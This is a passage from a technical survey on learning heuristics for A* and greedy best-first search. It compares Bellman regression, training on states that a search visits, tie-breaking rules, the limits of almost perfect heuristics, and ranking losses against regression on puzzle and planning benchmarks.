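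Aichmüller and colleagues find dead ends by searching. Their heuristic scores pairs of a state and an action, and if the action leads to a state where no further action is possible, the pair gets a fixed penalty as its label. On The Witness, a puzzle where avoiding dead ends matters, GBFS with their heuristic solved all 1,000 test problems, while an earlier system with GBFS solved 290. The two systems differ in their networks and training, so the labels may explain only part of this gap. On ten families of planning problems, removing the penalty labels had the smallest effect of the three changes the researchers tested, though they note that only a few of these families have dead ends.

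### Bellman regression on sampled states

The training method in Agostinelli's DeepXube package does not need solved problems. It fits the heuristic to *Bellman targets*, which combine edge costs with the current estimates for a state's successors. A program can compute such a target for any state it can generate, whether or not that state is on a plan.

The current estimates come from a *target network*, a copy of the heuristic that changes only at intervals. In DeepXube, it starts at 0 for every state. If every step costs 1 and training fits all the targets exactly, a state's value after k rounds is the smaller of k and its true cost-to-go. Correct values spread outward from the goal by one step per round. The value of a dead end where moves are still possible, like the Sokoban position with the stuck box, rises by 1 per round without limit.

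This works if training covers all the states, but on a partial sample the loss can again be misleading. In the 2,047-state example, the heuristic's value of 4 for the start is correct, but its Bellman target is 1 + min(3, 0) = 1 because the root of the tree has a value of 0. If the sample contains the start but not the root, training lowers the start's value from 4 to 1. The *Bellman error*, the difference between the value and its target, falls from 3 to 0, while the error against the true cost-to-go rises from 0 to 3.

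*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) makes the same point for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. With a single recorded transition, the values can be arbitrarily wrong even when the Bellman error is zero. The error can also be arbitrarily large when the values are correct. But if the Bellman error is zero at every state and action the policy may visit, the values there are guaranteed to be correct.

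So it still matters which states are sampled. Agostinelli describes sampling them with random walks backwards from the goal when moves are reversible, and with forward walks for many other problems. If a problem has many dead ends, most forward walks may end in one and leave much of the state space unexplored.

### Training on the states a search visits

Another approach is to collect the training states from the search itself. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Scherer (2017), in *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation*, did this using an oracle with access to the whole map. In each round they ran searches guided partly by the oracle and partly by the current learner, sampled random moments from those searches, and labeled each with the oracle's cost-to-go. They then retrained the learner on these and the earlier data. The oracle can compute the cost-to-go of all states at once, but only on a map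 small enough to solve completely.

Hadar and colleagues combined search with Bellman targets, so they needed no oracle. Their method starts from a randomly sampled state and runs a search for a fixed number of expansions, called the horizon. The states in this search become training examples. To label a state, the method takes each unexpanded state reachable from it, adds the path cost to that unexpanded state's current estimate, and keeps the lowest total. To compute all the labels together, it connects every unexpanded state to an extra node, with the state's estimate as the edge cost, and finds the shortest distances backwards from that node.

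On the 2,047-state example, A* with a horizon of 8 expands the start and the top seven states of the tree. The root of the tree is then three steps from the nearest unexpanded state, which has a value of 0, so the root's label is 3, compared with 1 for a single-step Bellman target. The start's label rises from 1 to 4, which is correct. The root's label is still far too low, but it already equals the value of the competing plan state.

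The experiment separated the effect of the states from the effect of the labels by comparing seven versions:

- one with random states and single-step labels
- three with states from searches and single-step labels, with horizons of 10, 50 and 100
- three with states and labels from searches, with the same horizons

Hadar and colleagues trained each version three times on the Rubik's cube, a 35-tile sliding puzzle and a 7 × 7 version of Lights Out, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. All versions used the same network and about the same amount of data, roughly 10 billion examples for the first two puzzles and 1 billion for Lights Out. They then ran a weighted form of A* on 200 test problems per puzzle, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The search expanded between 1 and 10,000 states at a time. Larger batches use a graphics processor more efficiently but make the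 search depend less on the heuristic.

On the Rubik's cube, the version trained on random states solved 68.8% of the problems when the search expanded one state at a time. The versions trained on states from searches of 10 or 50 expansions, also with single-step labels, solved all of them and generated roughly a hundredth as many states. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of training states matters, since the label rule stayed the same. When the search expanded larger batches of states, every version solved all the problems, though the one trained on random states still generated more states.

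In Lights Out, the version with random states solved only 4.7% to 13.2% of the problems, depending on the batch size, and the other versions did better. On the sliding puzzle, nearly all versions solved nearly all the problems, but the version with random states searched much more when the batch size was one.

The researchers also looked for *depression regions*, groups of states where the heuristic greatly underestimates the cost-to-go. In one sliding-puzzle position, most tiles were in place and the others were close to their targets, but solving it still took many moves. The version trained on random states gave this position a value of 3.1, while the other six versions gave it values between 14.6 and 16.3. Such positions are rare in a random sample.

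On the Rubik's cube, single-step labels consistently did better than labels from the whole search, while on Lights Out the whole-search labels did better except at a horizon of 10. Longer horizons did not always help either. With a batch size of one, some versions with horizons of 50 and 100 left some cube problems unsolved. All three puzzles have reversible moves and therefore no dead ends, so the study does not test the method on cases like the tree.

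Training took 3 to 4 days per run for Lights Out and 10 to 12 for the Rubik's cube. Agostinelli notes that searches guided by the target network may visit different states from searches guided by the newer network in training. DeepXube can keep the training states up to date by using the newer network instead, but then the parallel processes have to wait for one another, and the program has to evaluate the networks twice as often.

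Even if training matches the search on small problems, larger problems can bring new states. Aichmüller and colleagues trained a heuristic through repeated searches on block-stacking problems with at most 29 blocks. When a program took the action with the best score at each step, it solved every test problem, with up to 488 blocks. Weighted A*, with h multiplied by 2, solved only 79% within the search limits. The researchers attribute this to the huge number of possible actions in large problems and to the learned scores, which are more reliable for comparing actions within one state than for comparing different states across the open list.

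## Why can a nearly exact heuristic still leave a search slow?

If training covers every state and the heuristic equals h* everywhere, A* expands only states on optimal paths. The five-state graph had one such path, but many problems have an enormous number, so the search may expand far more states than its final path contains.

### Seventy optimal paths

Chrestien and colleagues describe a 5 × 5 grid on which an agent starts at (4, 4) and must reach (0, 0). It can move only left or down, one square at a time, and each move costs 1. Every path has four leftward and four downward moves, so there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 paths, and each costs 8. At square (x, y), the cost so far, g, is 8 − x − y, and the exact remaining cost, h*, is x + y. So g + h* is 8 at all 25 squares, and they all tie.

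The number of squares A* expands depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks the tied state with the lowest h, it always continues from the square nearest the goal, so it follows one path and expands 8 squares before reaching the goal. If it picks the tied state with the lowest g, it works outward from the start and expands all 24 other squares before the goal. The regression loss is zero in both cases, and both searches return a path of 8 moves.

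The damage is limited here because A* keeps one entry per square, however many paths lead there. The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the grid, but the number of squares grows only quadratically. On a 20 × 20 grid, which has more than 35 billion optimal paths but only 400 squares, A* expands 38 squares with the good rule and 399 with the bad one.

Chrestien, Komenda and colleagues (2022) write in *A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\** that zero squared error gives "a false sense of security" for this kind of reason. They argue that on problems with many optimal paths, a heuristic must also learn to break ties.

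### What tie-breaking rules can do

The original description of A* let the search pick any tied state, as long as it preferred a goal. Preferring low h later became standard. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, tested how much the choice matters on 1,104 problems from planning competitions. They used LM-cut, an admissible heuristic that a planner computes from the problem description, and allowed five minutes per problem.

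| Rule for states with equal g + h | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Oldest first | 443 |
| Random | 449 (average of ten runs) |
| Newest first | 558 |
| Lowest h, then oldest first | 558 |
| Lowest h, then newest first | 565 |

Breaking ties by taking the newest state works almost as well as taking the state with the lowest h. If every step has a positive cost, a successor that ties with its parent on g + h has a higher g and therefore a lower h, so both rules push the search toward the goal. In many of these problems, nearly all the states that A* might expand are tied, with g + h exactly equal to the optimal cost.

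Both rules become less useful when some actions are free. If a planner minimises fuel, for example, loading a parcel costs nothing. A free action doesn't change g and often doesn't change h either, so long chains of states can tie on both. Asai and Fukunaga built 620 problems of this kind by setting most action costs in existing problems to zero. When A* broke ties by taking the lowest h and then the oldest state, it solved 15 of 20 elevator problems with the original costs, but 7 when only upward movement had a cost. A more accurate heuristic would not always help, because a state one free action away from a goal has a true cost-to-go of 0, and any higher value would be an overestimate.

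Corrêa, Pereira and Ritt tested this in *Analyzing Tie-Breaking Strategies for the A\* Algorithm*, using problems small enough to compute h\*. On one elevator problem, A\* expanded 349,108 states when it used h\* to break ties, whether its main heuristic was h\* or LM-cut. With LM-cut and a better tie-breaking rule, it expanded 18 states.

The better rule adds a tiny cost to every action, computes the exact cost-to-go under the new costs, adds g, and picks the state with the lowest sum. The added cost is too small to make a suboptimal path look better than an optimal one, so it only favors the paths with fewer steps among the optimal ones. Corrêa and colleagues prove that no other rule expands fewer states, provided that no step lowers the main heuristic by more than the step's cost. But the rule needs exact costs-to-go, which the search doesn't have.

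A practical version uses a quick estimate that adds 1 to each action's cost. On the 620 problems with free actions, the search solved 352 with this estimate, up from 251 with the same estimate under the original costs. The gain was smaller on the 1,104 ordinary problems, from 548 solved to 562.

Small implementation details also affect such counts. On the 5 × 5 grid, the low-g rule expands 23 squares instead of 24 if the search prefers a goal among tied states. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (2026) therefore keeps the heuristic, successor order, duplicate handling and goal preference fixed when comparing tie-breaking rules.

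### Twenty independent subtasks

No tie-breaking rule helps if the heuristic is slightly too low everywhere except at the goal. Suppose an agent must complete twenty subtasks in any order, each taking one step at a cost of 1. A state records which subtasks are finished, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. All 20! orders (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) are optimal plans with a total cost of 20, and every state lies on at least one of them.

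After k subtasks, g = k and h* = 20 − k, so g + h* is 20 at every state. As on the grid, A* with exact values and the low-h rule expands only the states on one path, here 20 states excluding the goal. With the low-g rule, it expands all 1,048,575 non-goal states.

Now suppose the heuristic is 1 too low at every non-goal state and correctly gives 0 at the goal. Then g + h is 19 at every non-goal state and 20 at the goal. A* always expands a state with the lowest sum, so it must expand all 1,048,575 non-goal states before it can stop. No tie-breaking rule can reduce that number, because the goal never ties with a non-goal state.

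Doubling h* has the opposite effect. The sum becomes k + 2(20 − k) = 40 − k, which falls by 1 with each finished subtask, so A* continues from the state it has just reached and expands 20 states, whatever the rule. The error at each state equals the number of unfinished subtasks, which has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5 over all states, so the mean squared error is 10² + 5 = 105.

| Heuristic | MSE | States expanded, low-h rule | States expanded, low-g rule |
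|---|---|---|---|
| h* | 0 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 0.001 too low at non-goal states | 0.000001 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 too low at non-goal states | about 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 too high at non-goal states | about 1 | 20 | 1,048,556 |
| 2h* | 105 | 20 | 20 |

The size of the underestimate makes no difference in this problem. When all costs are whole numbers, though, a program can round the heuristic up, which removes an error of 0.001 but not an error of 1. An error of 1 at every state, including the goal, would be harmless because all the sums would be equal again.

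A* is slow with these underestimates because it has to rule out cheaper plans. If an admissible heuristic gives a sum of 19, a plan costing 19 might still exist, so A* has to check before it can return a plan costing 20. Doubling h* gives up the guarantee of finding a cheapest plan, but that doesn't matter here because every order of the subtasks costs the same.

An underestimate can even speed up the search if it affects the right states. Suppose only the 20 non-goal states on one optimal path are 1 too low, which gives an MSE of about 0.00002. Each of these states has a sum of 19 and every other state has a sum of 20, so A* with the low-h rule follows that path straight to the goal. The heuristic ranks one optimal path ahead of everything else, which is the ordering ranking losses are designed to produce.

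### Almost perfect heuristics on planning benchmarks

The subtask problem is artificial, but Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, found the same behaviour in standard planning benchmarks. They call a heuristic almost perfect if it differs from h* by at most a constant. They analysed max(h* − c, 0), which is c below h*, or 0 where h* is less than c. They counted only the states whose g + h is below the optimal cost. A* has to expand all of these under any tie-breaking rule, so the counts are lower bounds on the number of states it expands.

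In the Gripper benchmark, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another, in any pairs and any order. If the number of balls is even, almost every state with an even number in each room lies on an optimal plan. A* with a heuristic that is off by 1 must then expand three fewer than half of all reachable states. With 16 balls, that is 5,046,269 states for a plan of 47 steps. If the heuristic is off by 3, A* must expand 10,092,510 states, all but 34 of the reachable ones.

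Gripper is easy for planners that don't have to prove their plans optimal. According to Helmert and Röger, such planners solved all 20 standard Gripper problems in a few milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners of the time solved at most 8.

In another benchmark, an elevator collects passengers from different floors and takes them all to the ground floor. With an error of 4 and n passengers, A* can avoid expanding about (2/3)ⁿ of the states, which is 0.03% for 20 passengers.

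In the third family of problems, the task is to move the top block of a single tower to the bottom. The robot can arrange the other blocks in many ways before it rebuilds the tower. With a heuristic error of 1, A* must expand at least 32 states for 5 blocks, 17,045 for 10 and 103,071,652 for 15.

These results are consistent with Ira Pohl's 1977 theorem that A* needs only a linear number of expansions if the heuristic's error is at most a constant, because Pohl assumed a single goal and only one route to each state. Suppose moves in such a tree are reversible and cost 1. Every step away from the solution path then adds 2 to the total cost, one to leave and one to return. If the heuristic is too low by c, A* goes fewer than c/2 steps off the path, so it wastes at most a fixed number of expansions at each state on the path. But in the subtask problem, a state with ten finished subtasks has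 10! routes leading to it, and moving to a different state often adds nothing to the total cost.

Dinh et al. (2007), in *On the Value of Good Advice*, covered problems with several goals. They proved that when A* uses a heuristic accurate to within a small factor, its effort has an upper bound that depends on the distribution of solution costs. Helmert and Röger note that this work still assumes only one route to each state.

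The proofs for the elevator and the blocks cover only chosen families of problems, so they don't show what happens on average. Helmert and Röger also counted states on the competition problems themselves. The count clearly grew exponentially for Gripper and the elevator problems, but the evidence was weaker for block stacking and for Logistics, a package-delivery benchmark. On one Logistics problem with a 44-step plan, the count rose from 17,617 with an error of 1 to 1,173,096 with an error of 4.

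The bounds also assume that the heuristic never overestimates, which regression does not ensure. But errors in both directions may not make the search much faster. If the heuristic for the twenty subtasks is 1 too low at a random half of the non-goal states and 1 too high at the rest, A* still expands roughly half a million states, because it must expand nearly all the states with a sum of 19 before it reaches the goal.

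Helmert and Röger conclude that refining a heuristic beyond a certain point helps little unless it becomes perfect. For the benchmarks that are NP-hard to solve optimally, a polynomial-time algorithm for even an almost perfect heuristic would imply P = NP. They recommend changing the search instead, for example by treating equivalent states as one. The balls in Gripper are interchangeable, and a planner that uses this can solve the problem in polynomial time. If the twenty subtasks are interchangeable too, a program only has to record how many are finished. That leaves 21 states, and A* with the heuristic that is 1 too low expands 20 of them.

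*Learning Efficiency Meets Symmetry Breaking* (2025) combines this kind of pruning with learned heuristics. Its tests include six extra families of problems with many symmetrical states. The method helps less when the subtasks are all different, because finishing one is then not equivalent to finishing another. A planner could instead limit the orders in which it considers independent steps, but Helmert and Röger note that this is difficult to combine with detecting duplicate states in A*.

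### Greedy search is faster but can pay more

GBFS avoids most of this work because it stops at the first goal it selects, without proving that the path is optimal. With the heuristic that is 1 too low, it finishes the twenty subtasks after 20 or 21 expansions. If every step costs the same and the heuristic is exact, GBFS expands only states on an optimal path, because each expansion adds a state that is one step closer to the goal than any other on the open list.

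This no longer holds when edge costs differ. On the five-state graph, exact values led GBFS to a path that cost 11 when the best cost 10. The gap would be much larger if the edge from A to B cost 800 instead of 8. The exact cost-to-go of every state would stay the same, so GBFS would still choose B, and its path would cost 803 when the best still cost 10.

On some graphs, no reasonable heuristic would make GBFS find the cheapest path. Chrestien and colleagues give an example in which a direct edge from the start to the goal costs 9 and a detour through one other state costs 2. The goal is on the open list after the first expansion, so GBFS selects it next if its heuristic value is lower than the other state's. They suggest judging GBFS by the number of expansions rather than by solution cost, since people who use it usually just want a solution.

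### Several optimal plans in the training data

When a problem has many optimal plans, the solver that produces the training data has to pick one or more. The plans don't conflict for regression, because they all give the same cost-to-go for a state they share, but they can conflict for losses that compare states. On the 5 × 5 grid, a plan that begins with a move left implies that the left square should score better than the square below, and a plan that begins with a move down implies the reverse, so no heuristic can satisfy both.

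Chrestien and colleagues fitted a separate value for each of the 25 squares, using a ranking loss designed for A*. When they trained on one plan, A* followed it. When they trained on two plans, one starting left and the other down, the first square of each plan received the same value. This tie was harmless, because A* ended up on a training plan whichever square it chose.

With all 70 plans in the training set, A* again expanded only states on one optimal path. The fitted values ranged from −210 to 163, although the true costs-to-go are between 0 and 8. The conflict between plans produced a useful way of breaking ties, because squares that lie on more plans scored better than others at the same distance. After two moves, for example, 40 of the 70 plans pass through the middle square (3, 3) and 15 through each of the two outer squares. The middle square received a value of 134.38, which is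 slightly lower and therefore better than the outer squares' 134.66.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment trained and tested on the same small grid, and every square had its own adjustable value. A neural network shares its parameters across many problems. If the solver orders equivalent steps arbitrarily, the network may use capacity to learn orderings that don't carry over to new problems.

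Even a single plan can produce misleading comparisons. In the subtask problem, the first step of the training plan finishes one subtask, and the 19 alternatives are just as good. The second step has 18 equally good alternatives, and so on, for a total of 19 + 18 + … + 0 = 190. If the loss requires the chosen state to be strictly better than its siblings, the exact h* fails all 190 comparisons because it gives equally good states the same value.

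*Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning* (2025) extends the ranking method of Chen and Thiébaux to heuristics that score sets of actions, and relaxes the requirement on siblings. Each step of the plan must improve the score by a margin of 1, but the margin between a chosen option and its siblings is 0, so the chosen option only has to score as well as they do, because they may be equally good. The same margins applied to states would allow h* in the subtask problem. But they also allow ties, so the search still needs a good tie-breaking rule. A strict margin can train the heuristic to break ties, but only if the solver's choices follow a pattern that the model can learn.

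Collecting more labels does not settle which approach is better. According to the review *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), most studies ask an expert, such as a solver, for one label per state. Some collect several and combine them by majority vote or averaging, which reduces the effect of the expert's errors. But when a solver picks different subtasks on different runs, none of its answers is wrong. A majority vote would keep the subtask the solver happened to pick most often and discard 19 others that are equally good.

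## Does it work better to train a heuristic to rank states?

A search uses its heuristic only to choose which state on the open list to expand next. Several groups have therefore trained heuristics with losses that compare states with one another, instead of comparing each state's value with its true cost-to-go. These *ranking losses* beat regression in most published tests. But in many of them the ranking loss also uses more states than regression does, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from ranking itself.

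### The perfect-ranking condition

At best, a search expands only the states on one optimal path, so a ten-step path takes ten expansions. Chrestien and colleagues call such a search *strictly optimally efficient* and work out what conditions the heuristic must meet to achieve it.

Suppose the search has expanded only states on some optimal path. The open list then holds the next state on that path and the states that branch off it. The heuristic is a *perfect ranking* if, at every step, the next path state has a strictly lower score (g + h for A*, h for GBFS) than everything else on the open list. According to their theorem, a search is strictly optimally efficient on a problem exactly when its heuristic is a perfect ranking for that problem. This is because the search never leaves the path if the next path state always has the lowest score, and if some other state has a lower score, the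 search expands that state first.

The "exactly when" assumes that ties may be broken badly. On the 5 × 5 grid, every square had the same score, but A* with exact values and a good tie-breaking rule expanded only the squares on one path.

On the five-state graph, the optimal path is A–C–D–E, and B is the only rival. A perfect ranking has to satisfy three inequalities:

| States expanded so far | Condition for A* | Condition for GBFS |
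|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + h(C) < 8 + h(B) | h(C) < h(B) |
| A, C | 6 + h(D) < 8 + h(B) | h(D) < h(B) |
| A, C, D | 10 + h(E) < 8 + h(B) | h(E) < h(B) |

With the exact costs-to-go, each A* condition becomes 10 < 11, so h* is a perfect ranking for A* here. For GBFS, the first two conditions become 8 < 3 and 4 < 3, which are false. A heuristic that is 1 at B and 0 everywhere else has an MSE of 36.8, but it meets all three GBFS conditions, so GBFS finds the optimal path. It fails the third condition for A*, which therefore expands B as well.

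If all steps cost the same, a perfect ranking for A* is also perfect for GBFS, but a perfect ranking for GBFS is not always perfect for A*. The next state on the path is at least as deep as any other state on the open list, so its g is at least as high. A perfect ranking for A* still gives it the lowest g + h, so its h must also be the lowest.

No training method can be expected to produce a perfect ranking on every problem, because computing one is as hard as solving the problem. The condition is still useful because it shows which comparisons matter. For example, the search never has to compare two states on the path, because they are never on the open list together.

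### Turning the condition into a loss

For a path state s and a rival t on the same open list, let r be the score of s minus the score of t. The heuristic gets the pair wrong if r is positive. Counting the wrong pairs gives a 0–1 error, which is as hard to train on as the one in classification. Chrestien and colleagues use the same remedy, the logistic loss:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^r), summed over all pairs

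For A*, r = g(s) + h(s) − g(t) − h(t)

For GBFS, r = h(s) − h(t)

On the five-state graph, each version gives a lower loss to the heuristic that suits its search:

| Heuristic | MSE | GBFS ranking loss | A* ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact h* | 0 | 6.37 | 0.94 |
| 1 at B, 0 elsewhere | 36.8 | 0.94 | 1.36 |

The logistic loss never reaches zero, and widening the gap between two correctly ranked states always lowers it a little. This is why the values fitted to the 5 × 5 grid range so widely. These values no longer measure distance to the goal, and the goal's own value need not be 0.

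Dead ends are easier to handle in ranking than in regression, because the heuristic only has to rank them below states on the path, and nobody has to choose a finite target to replace infinity. The derivative of log(1 + e^r) with respect to r is always between 0 and 1, so one dead end cannot dominate a training step.

The logistic loss does treat every rival as worse, even one that is just as good. Chen and Thiébaux avoid this with a different set of requirements for each step of the plan:

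- h(parent) − h(state) ≥ the cost of the step
- h(sibling) − h(state) ≥ 0, for every sibling

A tie satisfies the second requirement, so exact values have zero loss even in the problem with twenty independent subtasks.

Their heuristic is a weighted sum of features, so the requirements are linear in the weights, and a standard solver can find the weights by linear programming. The programme minimises the total shortfall, meaning the total amount by which the requirements are missed, plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. The second term pushes many weights to zero. For neural networks, they use the total shortfall as the training loss.

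The number of requirements grows linearly with the length of the plan, because each plan state is compared only with its parent and its siblings. Comparisons with the parent's siblings are unnecessary. A plan state scores below its parent, and the parent scores no higher than its own siblings, so the state also scores below those siblings.

### Ranking the states of a single plan

*Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016) tests the idea by training linear models with two methods on the same states, taken from good plans for at most ten solved problems per domain. One method is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The other is a ranking support vector machine, which penalises pairs of states from the same plan that are in the wrong order. The features come from approximate plans that an existing heuristic,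 FF, computes for each state.

These are the results with features that describe pairs of actions. The errors are root mean squared errors (RMSE) on held-out training problems:

| Domain | Regression: RMSE | Regression: problems solved | Ranking: RMSE | Ranking: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 3.8 | 15 | 419 | 34 |
| Transport | 27.6 | 4 | 162 | 20 |
| Parking | 4.3 | 2 | 18.3 | 8 |
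| No-mystery | 1.6 | 2 | 39.4 | 2 |

In Elevators, the ranking model's error was more than a hundred times larger than the regression model's, but GBFS solved 34 of 35 problems with it. Both models were trained on the same states, so extra data cannot explain the difference. Ranking has the advantage of never comparing states from different problems. A regression model has to give consistent distances across all the training problems, although a search deals with only one problem at a time.

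Garrett and colleagues also measured how well each heuristic ordered the states of a plan, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

They report that τ seemed to rise with the number of problems solved within a domain, while RMSE did not. But the relation is loose. In Elevators, the regression model in the table solved 15 problems with a τ of 0.9971, while a ranking model with simpler features solved 34 with a slightly lower τ of 0.9967.

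No-mystery shows a bigger limitation. The ranking model had a τ of 0.9968, but the planner solved only 2 of 10 problems with it, compared with 4 with the original FF heuristic. The domain has many dead ends, but successful plans contain none, so τ does not measure how well the heuristic distinguishes dead ends from other states.

### Eight domains and two searches

Chrestien and colleagues compared ranking and regression in neural networks. They used the same network within each domain and changed only the loss. For three grid puzzles, they trained on small or easy problems and also tested on harder ones. In Sokoban, for example, training problems had three boxes and test problems had up to seven. They limited the search to ten minutes per problem on the grid puzzles and five seconds on the other five domains.

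The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with each search using the ranking loss designed for it:

| Domain | A*, squared error | A*, ranking | GBFS, squared error | GBFS, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 92 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| N-Puzzle | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Spanner | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Elevators | 36 | 91 | 76 | 85 |
| Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51 | 76 | 51 | 71 |
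| Maze with teleports, 60 × 60 | 32 | 49 | 34 | 48 |
| Sliding puzzle, 5 × 5 | 80 | 88 | 84 | 87 |

The largest gain was on Elevators, where ranking also cut the average number of states A* expanded from 657 to 33. On the 5 × 5 sliding puzzle, that average fell only from 1,559 to 1,521, although A* solved somewhat more problems.

The paper says its ranking losses are "always better" than squared error. This is true of the A* results, but in GBFS the two losses tied on four of the eight domains. On Ferry, squared error solved 100% of the test problems in GBFS, while the ranking loss designed for A* solved 98%. That gap is too small to count against ranking, because with only about twelve Ferry test problems, two percentage points amount to roughly one failure over three training runs. The ties are more informative, because they show squared error was already good enough for GBFS on the easier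 domains.

With the squared-error heuristic, A* solved 36% of the Elevators problems and GBFS solved 76%. Switching to GBFS therefore gained 40 percentage points, compared with the 55 that A* gained from the ranking loss. A user who needs a solution of any quality could get much of the benefit without retraining the heuristic.

The ranking loss also has to match the search algorithm. On Spanner, A* expanded 55 states on average with the loss designed for it and 546 with the loss designed for GBFS.

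### How much comes from the extra states?

In these experiments, squared error used only the states on the solution path. The A* and GBFS ranking losses also used states one action away from the path. Better results with the ranking losses could therefore come from comparing states, from the extra states, or from both.

Chrestien and colleagues included a loss that helps to separate the two. It compares each path state only with the one before it, by adding log(1 + e^(h(state) − h(parent))) for each step, so it sees exactly the same states as squared error. With A*, the percentages solved were:

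| Domain | Squared error | Ranking, path states only | Ranking, path and neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 36 | 75 | 91 |
| Spanner | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 92 | 100 | 98 |
| Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51 | 59 | 76 |
| Maze with teleports, 60 × 60 | 32 | 35 | 49 |
| Sliding puzzle, 5 × 5 | 80 | 84 | 88 |

On Elevators, 39 points of the 55-point gain came without any extra states. In the hard Sokoban and maze problems, most of the gain appeared only when the loss included the neighbours. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the extra states, because the path-only loss also leaves out g, which the A* loss includes.

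Including neighbouring states in the loss was not enough by itself. Another loss in the comparison, by Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, used the same neighbouring states but kept the values close to distances. It required a state's best successor to score at least 1 lower than the state, and the values on the path to stay between h* and 2h*, but it did not require the right successor to score lower than the wrong ones. A* with a heuristic trained on this loss solved 66% of the Elevators problems, 53% of the six-box Sokoban problems and 31% of the largest mazes.

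A cleaner test would compute the true cost-to-go of every neighbour and train the regression model on these labels. None of the later comparisons on competition problems described below did this. Garrett and colleagues came closest by training on sampled successors of the plan states. They found that this made their learners slightly worse, and suggested that it improved accuracy locally but reduced it over the whole plan. They gave no figures, and the result may not hold for neural networks because their models were linear and had few features.

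The distinction may not matter much to someone building a planner. A ranking loss has the advantage that it can use the neighbours without the labels regression needs, which are hard to obtain. But this advantage comes from data being easier to get, and doesn't show that order is a better training target than distance when both are available.

### Later tests on competition problems

Chen and Thiébaux tested their ranking method on 720 planning problems from eight domains, using greedy best-first search (GBFS) with a five-minute limit. Their *kernel model* counts patterns in a graph that represents the problem and applies a linear formula to the counts. When trained to rank states, this model solved 445 problems, compared with 379 when trained by regression.

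| Domain (90 problems each) | Kernel model, regression | Kernel model, ranking | Neural network, regression | Neural network, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 22 | 19 | 18 | 24 |
| Childsnack | 22 | 90 | 17 | 22 |
| Ferry | 70 | 71 | 60 | 60 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 63 | 64 |
| Rovers | 22 | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| Satellite | 23 | 16 | 19 | 14 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Transport | 40 | 46 | 34 | 38 |
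| Total | 379 | 445 | 319 | 326 |

Ranking helped the kernel model solve 66 more problems in total, but the gain came entirely from Childsnack, a domain where the planner makes and serves sandwiches. There, the model solved all 90 problems with ranking and only 22 with regression. This is an impressive result, but in only one domain, and ranking solved two fewer problems than regression over the other seven together. With ranking, the neural network solved seven more problems in total but fewer on Rovers and Satellite. Chen and Thiébaux call the two approaches incomparable across domains, and acknowledge that their ranking models use more training data.

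The kernel comparison changes the fitting method as well as the loss. The regression version uses support vector regression, while the ranking version uses the linear programme with its penalty on the weights. The neural-network comparison isolates the effect of the loss better because it uses the same architecture with MSE and the ranking loss, and it shows a smaller difference.

*Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings* (Hao, Trevizan and colleagues, 2024) reports more consistent gains. The method passes two states through the same neural network, subtracts one output vector from the other and takes a weighted sum of the differences. The sign of the result predicts which state the search should prefer. The training loss is a squared error, but its target is the outcome of the comparison instead of the cost-to-go.

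Because the last step is linear, the trained network can also give each state a single number. GBFS then sorts its open list by that number as usual, without running the network on every pair.

Each plan state has to beat its parent and its siblings. As in the linear programme, the older rivals follow from these comparisons. For a plan of 50 steps with ten successors per state, this takes 500 pairs, compared with 11,475 for the perfect-ranking loss. The researchers tried three kinds of training with two existing network designs, on 900 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each:

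| Network | Regression on h* | Perfect-ranking loss | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE | 345 | 389 | 421 |
| STRIPS-HGN | 233 | 111 | 307 |

With GOOSE, pairwise ranking did at least as well as regression in all ten domains and solved 76 more problems in total, 48 of them in Spanner and Blocksworld. With STRIPS-HGN, ranking did better in every domain except Miconic, where it solved two fewer problems. These results are the best evidence for ranking on competition problems, though here too only the ranking models were trained on states outside the plan.

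STRIPS-HGN solved fewer than half as many problems when trained with the perfect-ranking loss as it did with regression, and training did not converge on two domains. Hao and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the slow network and the much larger number of pairs. They also used different test problems and an older version of STRIPS-HGN than Chrestien and colleagues did. Even so, a loss derived from the right condition can do worse than regression if the network has trouble training on it.

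No learned model beat the hand-designed FF heuristic, which solved 430 of the 900 problems. GOOSE with pairwise ranking generally expanded fewer states than FF, but the network takes longer to evaluate each one.

In the study of more than a million planning runs, Chen found a smaller gap between three regression methods and three ranking methods. The best totals out of 900 problems were:

| Method | Type | Problems solved |
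|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with a penalty on the weights (Lasso) | regression | 351 |
| Gaussian process regression | regression | 427 |
| Support vector regression | regression | 431 |
| Gaussian process classification | ranking | 401 |
| Linear programme | ranking | 437 |
| Ranking support vector machine | ranking | 447 |

The best ranking method solved 16 more problems than the best regression method, but two of the three regression methods beat the worst ranking method. The regression methods differed from each other by up to 80 problems. Every method's total is somewhat too high, because it is the highest of many results on the same test problems.

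Ranking again did better on Childsnack, where its best result was 47 against 30 for regression. Regression again did better on Satellite, with 51 against 46 for ranking. But ranking doesn't always do worse on Satellite, since both networks in the study by Hao and colleagues solved more Satellite problems with pairwise ranking.

### Ranking the actions within a state

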